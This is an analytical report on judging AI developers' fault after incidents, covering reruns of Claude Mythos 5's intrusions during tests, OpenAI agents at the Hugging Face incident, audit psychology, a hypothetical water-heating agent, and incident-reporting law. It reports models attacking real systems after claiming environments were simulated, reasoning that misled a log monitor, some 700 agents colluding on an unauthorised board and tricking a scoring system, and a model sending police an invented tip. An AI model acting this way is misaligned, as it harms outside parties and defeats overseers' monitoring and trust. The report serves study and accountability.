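The 82% comes from a scenario run by another AI system that was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would do harm in ordinary use. AISI's runs took place on the real internet, and 21% of them went wrong. The two tests used different tasks and definitions of harm, so neither figure establishes the model's true rate.

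Simulated tests of this kind also may not show how a model would act in a real situation. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake. A model that attacks a fake company because it knows the company is fake might leave a real one alone. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

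AISI's researchers do not think awareness of a simulation excuses the behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though Mythos 5 stood out. Mythos 5 had also written that real surroundings were simulated, so the same claim in a test is a poor reason to dismiss what it did there.

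### From tendency to fault

A rate of 82% shows that the harm was not a fluke, but it does not show that Anthropic was negligent. Negligence depends on what a careful developer would have found and done beforehand. A model could have a strong tendency that no reasonable test would have revealed, and a developer could have been careless even if its model's one harmful act was unlikely.

The two questions are connected, because a strong tendency takes only a few runs to detect. If a scenario produces severe harm 82% of the time, the chance of seeing no severe harm in five runs is about one in 5,000. Anyone who had tried this scenario on Mythos 5 five times would almost certainly have seen the problem, so the dispute is about whether a careful developer would have thought to try it.

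Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. But it had already published milder examples of both problems. One model had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. Another, Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched for users' credentials.

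These examples do not prove that anyone should have predicted the intrusions, since the relevant warnings are easier to pick out after an accident. The earliest incident was also in January, and a warning published later could not have prevented it. But a developer does not need to foresee the exact form of a harm. By the time of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic knew that its models sometimes pursued a task recklessly and argued their way around a rule. It should also have expected that tests would occasionally break and leave a model with no permitted way to finish. It could easily have inferred that a model in a broken test might get around a rule to complete its task.

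The case for fault is stronger for the simpler precautions. It would have made sense to check that a supposedly sealed environment was sealed, state which systems were out of bounds and monitor the runs, even for a model with no known tendency to break rules. These steps required little effort compared with the harm of a break-in at an unrelated company. Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to adopt all three.

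Anthropic's training decision is harder to judge. It had prepared a few early exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that came from imperfect information.

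An evaluator should be careful not to treat that admission as proof of negligence, because Anthropic made it after learning what had happened. At the time, it had weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy and little evidence that they helped. But a gap within the usual variation may mean only that the tests were too coarse to detect a real difference. Because the model was so capable of hacking, Anthropic had good reason to run more tests before choosing the more convenient version.

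It is also unclear whether the other version would have behaved better. In a later experiment, a wider set of such exercises lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. But Anthropic had only a few of these exercises when it made the decision. Running the rejected version through the same scenario would be a more direct test. If it did severe harm in fewer than 41% of runs, which is half the released version's rate, the exercises would probably have prevented a given harm of this kind. Courts can rarely get such direct evidence of what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently.

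### Weaknesses of the method

Most of Anthropic's reruns covered only part of an incident. A model that starts from a log full of its own attacks may continue because it has already been attacking, so the rerun can overstate how likely it would be to attack from a fresh start. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the computers under attack, and the real ones might have responded differently. Anthropic also studied the fourth incident much less closely than the other three.

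AI graders classified most of the results because there were too many for people to read. Anthropic trusts comparisons between two versions of a log more than any single rate, since a grader that is too strict about one version will probably be too strict about the other. This assumes that the thing being studied doesn't itself bias the graders. One of Anthropic's monitors, another AI system that reads logs, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the log, the monitor flagged about half. In that reasoning, the model had claimed that everything was simulated, and this had misled the monitor too.

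Anthropic was also investigating itself. It chose where to restart the models, what to change and how to grade the results, and its reputation depended on those results. The September findings are more credible because they reflect worse on Anthropic than the July ones, and it published the Mythos 5 log so that others could check its interpretation. But outsiders cannot repeat the reruns on the research model, because Anthropic has not released it.

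### What METR has found so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four Claude incidents. Anthropic promised to give METR wide access to logs and let staff share confidential information with it for an initial eight weeks, which the two organizations could extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

Two other METR publications on Anthropic do not settle the dispute between the July and September diagnoses. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR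 had found most informative.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, have reported on OpenAI's July incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid. About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they posted over 70,000 times on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the results.

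Reruns are informative because each is independent of the others. These 1,200 agents were reading one another's messages, so one agent's unusual idea could have spread to hundreds. The 58% that attacked (700 agents) therefore does not show how often a single agent would have attacked on its own.

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic appears to have had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs well before the attack, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have seen the danger. The outside investigation does not establish how well OpenAI responded to those signs. It concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and, according to Redwood Research, did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but in the text reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation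 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Anyone who reran a model from one of those would be starting from events that may never have happened.

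## What regulators and auditors should examine

Rerunning a model can show what it tends to do, but judging its developer also requires test records, competitors' practices and a standard of care. The order of review matters because evaluators will find it hard to ignore an injury once they have read about it. The procedure described here combines ideas from accounting and negligence law, and no statute or auditing standard prescribes it.

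### The scalded tenant

Fir, another imaginary developer, sells an agent that runs the hot water in 1,000 blocks of flats. On 1 March Fir releases an update that lets the agent change the temperature when tenants complain. On 12 June the agent responds to complaints about cold showers by heating one block's water to 70°C, and a tenant suffers serious burns. A mixing valve should have cooled the water before it reached the shower, but the valve was faulty and the landlord had put off repairing it.

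| Step | What the regulator finds |
|---|---|
| Fix the decision and its date | Fir released the update on 1 March without a temperature limit |
| Recover what Fir knew then | The agent had chosen dangerous temperatures in 4 of 200 simulated blocks, and an engineer had suggested a limit costing $50,000 a year |
| Set the standard of care before reading about the harm | A panel that has not heard about the burns estimates that the limit would prevent $300,000 of injuries a year, so a careful developer would have added it |
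| Ask whether meeting the standard would have prevented the harm | The agent chooses a dangerous temperature in 600 of 1,000 reruns without the limit and 12 of 1,000 with it |
| Compare peers | Three of Fir's four rivals had a limit by 1 March |
| Estimate the part due to chance | The agent overheated the water in nine blocks, but only one had a faulty valve |

The regulator can decide separately who is to blame, who should pay and what lessons to draw. Fir was careless, and would have been just as careless if every valve had worked. Only the burned tenant needs compensation, and Fir and the landlord might share the cost. The lessons apply to all nine blocks, to the rival without a limit and to any landlord who has stopped checking valves.

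If the limit had cost $500,000 a year, the panel would have excused Fir for leaving it out. The tenant might still have had a claim against the landlord, or against Fir under strict liability. Fir would also still have had a reason to look for a cheaper limit.

Suppose another landlord reported scalding water on 10 May, and Fir left the agent running. The panel should judge that decision separately, using the file as it stood that day. Otherwise, it might blame Fir for ignoring, in March, a complaint that didn't arrive until May.

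Even if the panel isn't told about the injury, its members may guess that something went wrong because a regulator sent them the file. The regulator could mix Fir's file with four others from releases that caused no known harm, and have the panel judge all five. This would also catch careless developers that had been lucky. Mixing files won't work for a famous accident, so regulators should have panels judge a sample of releases every few months, before anyone knows whether those releases will cause harm.

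### Too harsh on some, too lenient on others

After the panel has judged the release, it should hear about the burns, since an injury can be evidence of carelessness that the file did not show. People seem to misjudge how much weight to give such evidence. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, asked people how likely it was that an auditor had been negligent. They compared how much people changed their estimates after learning of a bad outcome with how much they should have, given their earlier beliefs. People were too harsh when negligence was fairly unlikely and too lenient when it was fairly likely. A later paper, *Judging Auditor Negligence*, says the harsh errors occurred when the correct probability was below 40%.

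Peecher and Piercey had predicted this from prospect theory, a theory of choice in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If an injury is four times as likely with a careless developer as with a careful one, a panel that initially puts the chance of carelessness at 5% should raise its estimate to 17% after an injury, and a panel that starts at 60% should raise it to 86%. Under a standard version of the theory's formula, people would treat the 17% as about 24% and the 86% as about 66%.

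Measures that reduce the influence of outcomes can backfire. If a developer's files are full of ignored warnings, jurors may already be giving the injury too little weight, and an instruction to discount it would help the developer. It is safer for a panel to write down a probability before it learns the outcome, then calculate how much the outcome should change it. The likelihood ratio used for this will be a rough guess, so the panel should try several. Starting from 60%, a ratio of two gives 75% and a ratio of six gives 90%, so in this case the choice of ratio makes little difference to the verdict.

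### Judging conduct or counting harms

Fir's panel judged conduct. An examination of conduct could have found the missing limit on 1 March, whereas a regulator that counted scalds would have had to wait for them to happen. For catastrophes, regulators have almost no alternative to examining conduct, because it can take more than a century without a disaster to tell a careful firm from a careless one.

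Examining conduct can also expose weak reasoning behind a correct conclusion, which counting catastrophes alone would miss. METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from one of its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's agreement depended on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

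Judging developers by their conduct has the drawback of rewarding paperwork. A developer can produce a long risk assessment without learning anything about its model, and may do so if that earns a good report. Auditors can make this harder by repeating a random sample of the tests a developer says it ran. If one test in ten never took place, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that didn't. But sampling won't reveal whether the tests that did take place were too easy.

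Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the available tests. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer kept all its promises and still not know whether its model was safe.

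One partial answer is to make developers' claims specific enough to disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify such claims. For example, one clear case in the logs would disprove the claim that no model had tried to subvert its developer's controls during internal use, whereas a statement that a company takes safety seriously is too vague for any log to disprove.

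American audit firms used to review one another's conduct, and critics thought these reviews lacked credibility. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that firms gained clients after good reviews and lost them after bad ones. This shows that clients took the reviews seriously, though not that the reviewers were right. Aobdia compared common measures of audit quality with the results of official inspections. AI regulators could similarly check whether developers with good conduct scores later have fewer incidents, and stop using scores that don't predict incidents.

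Regulators and auditors should give more weight to results when harms are frequent, appear quickly and are counted by someone other than the developer. A chatbot that answers millions of medical questions a week is a good candidate for this approach. They should give more weight to conduct when the possible harm is catastrophic or slow to appear, or when the product is too new to have a record. Near misses are useful in either case because they can outnumber injuries. Fir's logs, for example, contain nine overheated blocks but only one burned tenant. If a developer has excellent files but a rate of harm too high to be explained by chance, a regulator should not let the files settle the matter.

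### Caution that finds nothing

Judging by results also causes problems inside companies. An auditor who notices something odd in a client's accounts may spend days checking it and find no error. An experiment in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) found that superiors penalised auditors for this even when the extra checking was appropriate. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the study in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* and got the same result. Evaluators rewarded auditors for justified scepticism when they found an error and penalised them when they found none. The researchers tried to correct this and failed.

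Suppose safety staff at an AI developer delay a release to investigate a warning sign that has a one in ten chance of being a real fault. The delay costs $2 million, and releasing a model with the fault would cause $50 million of harm. Investigating prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so the delay is worth its cost, but in nine out of ten such cases the staff will find nothing. A manager who judges them by what they find will usually criticise them for making the right decision.

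Occasional bonuses may not make staff more sceptical. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* that rewarding auditors for costly scepticism could make them less sceptical on later tasks. The auditors treated the reward as a lucky gain and became reluctant to risk it, so they responded less to warning signs and were less willing to tell their managers about serious ones. Auditors became more sceptical when a supervisor consistently rewarded justified scepticism. A developer should therefore decide in advance which warning signs justify a delay, and treat staff who act on them equally well whether or not they find a problem.

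Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The decision was easier to defend than a delay in which testing finds no problem. But nobody will observe the harm it may have prevented, while the lost sales are easier to estimate. If a rival releases a similar model without an accident, OpenAI's staff may look overcautious. Their managers should judge them on the test results they had in September.

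### What the law makes developers record

Judging whether a developer could have controlled a failure requires evidence from before the harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. If they redact these documents, they must keep the full text for five years. A court can therefore find out what a developer promised before an accident. But the law does not generally require the developer to keep the internal messages and test logs that would show what its staff knew.

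SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Incident reports preserve fresh evidence of what happened, but developers write them after the event, so hindsight may distort their account of what they knew earlier. The definition of a critical incident leaves out much everyday harm, such as most bad advice from chatbots.

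A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident is of little use if the developer is slow to look for incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Regulators should record both when an incident happened and when the developer found it, and ask about any long gap between the two.

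The EU AI Act does more to preserve earlier evidence. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later study of an incident's causes.

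None of these laws clearly requires developers to keep the weights of every model version they have used, although nobody can rerun a model without them. It would be useful for developers, at each release, to also seal a copy of the weights, test results, risk forecasts and any written objections from staff. An outside body could hold a digital fingerprint of the sealed files, which would reveal any later change without disclosing their contents.

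### METR's desks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can also preserve evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

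In a negligence case after an accident, a court would want to compare what a company believed on a given date with what it told other people. METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research provides an example, though nobody was injured. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

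Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A court or regulator with the power to demand documents would therefore know roughly what to ask for.

METR's capacity is small compared with the job. Its assessment of Anthropic was done by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

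*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. That seems the more serious problem, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if no money changes hands. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports is evidence that it is not merely compliant, but a law guaranteeing access would be better than relying on either side's good character.

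Evaluators who visit several companies can also make peer comparisons that one company's files don't allow. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work covers training and internal use as well as finished models. This wider scope is valuable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

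The four agreements differ. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work inside, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised.

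Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so a dated record will exist, but it will stay within OpenAI's organisation unless somebody can compel its release.

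Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restricts some of the evidence that matters most in a negligence case. British Columbia's claim over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, depends on what OpenAI's employees told its leaders. An assessor who heard a similar account informally might be unable to report it, though Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Assessors should at least keep dated notes of such conversations in case a court orders their disclosure.

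### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. As Bot Mutiny summarises it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to stop the release or use of a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

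These evaluations would create a dated record, written by someone other than the developer, before any harm occurs. The quality of that evidence is doubtful. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department might never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could replace some existing evidence with weaker evidence.

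Under the draft, a judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft would not require the judge to consider the harm of allowing the release. People may already underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, as Kamin and Rachlinski noted about their drawbridge committee, and a one-sided instruction could make this worse.

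Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put ideas the company had already published into legal language and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and finds it inadequate. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws. A better bill would set minimum standards for evaluators and require them to keep their working papers.

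### Candid reports and injured people

American aviation law offers a compromise between encouraging candid reports and giving victims the evidence they need. Claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a suit for damages, but courts admit facts that its investigators collected.

A similar rule for AI would protect the analysis a developer writes after an incident but leave the underlying evidence available. Suppose Fir's engineers write in July that they should have added the temperature limit in March. The tenant's lawyers could not use that sentence as an admission of fault, but they could still use the simulations, the engineer's suggestion, the complaint from May and the agent's logs. These are better evidence because nobody produced them with hindsight.

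The protection must not cover documents written before the harm, or developers would label every warning a confidential safety report. It should also lapse if a developer reports late without good reason or destroys evidence. Regulators could still read the whole analysis and order changes.

Without the developer's analysis, victims may have no readable guide to thousands of pages of logs, and they can rarely afford an expert to write one. The regulator should therefore give them a factual summary that lists the model version, the tests the developer ran and the warnings it received, with the dates of each. California currently exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may encourage candour but can also leave victims unaware that a report exists.
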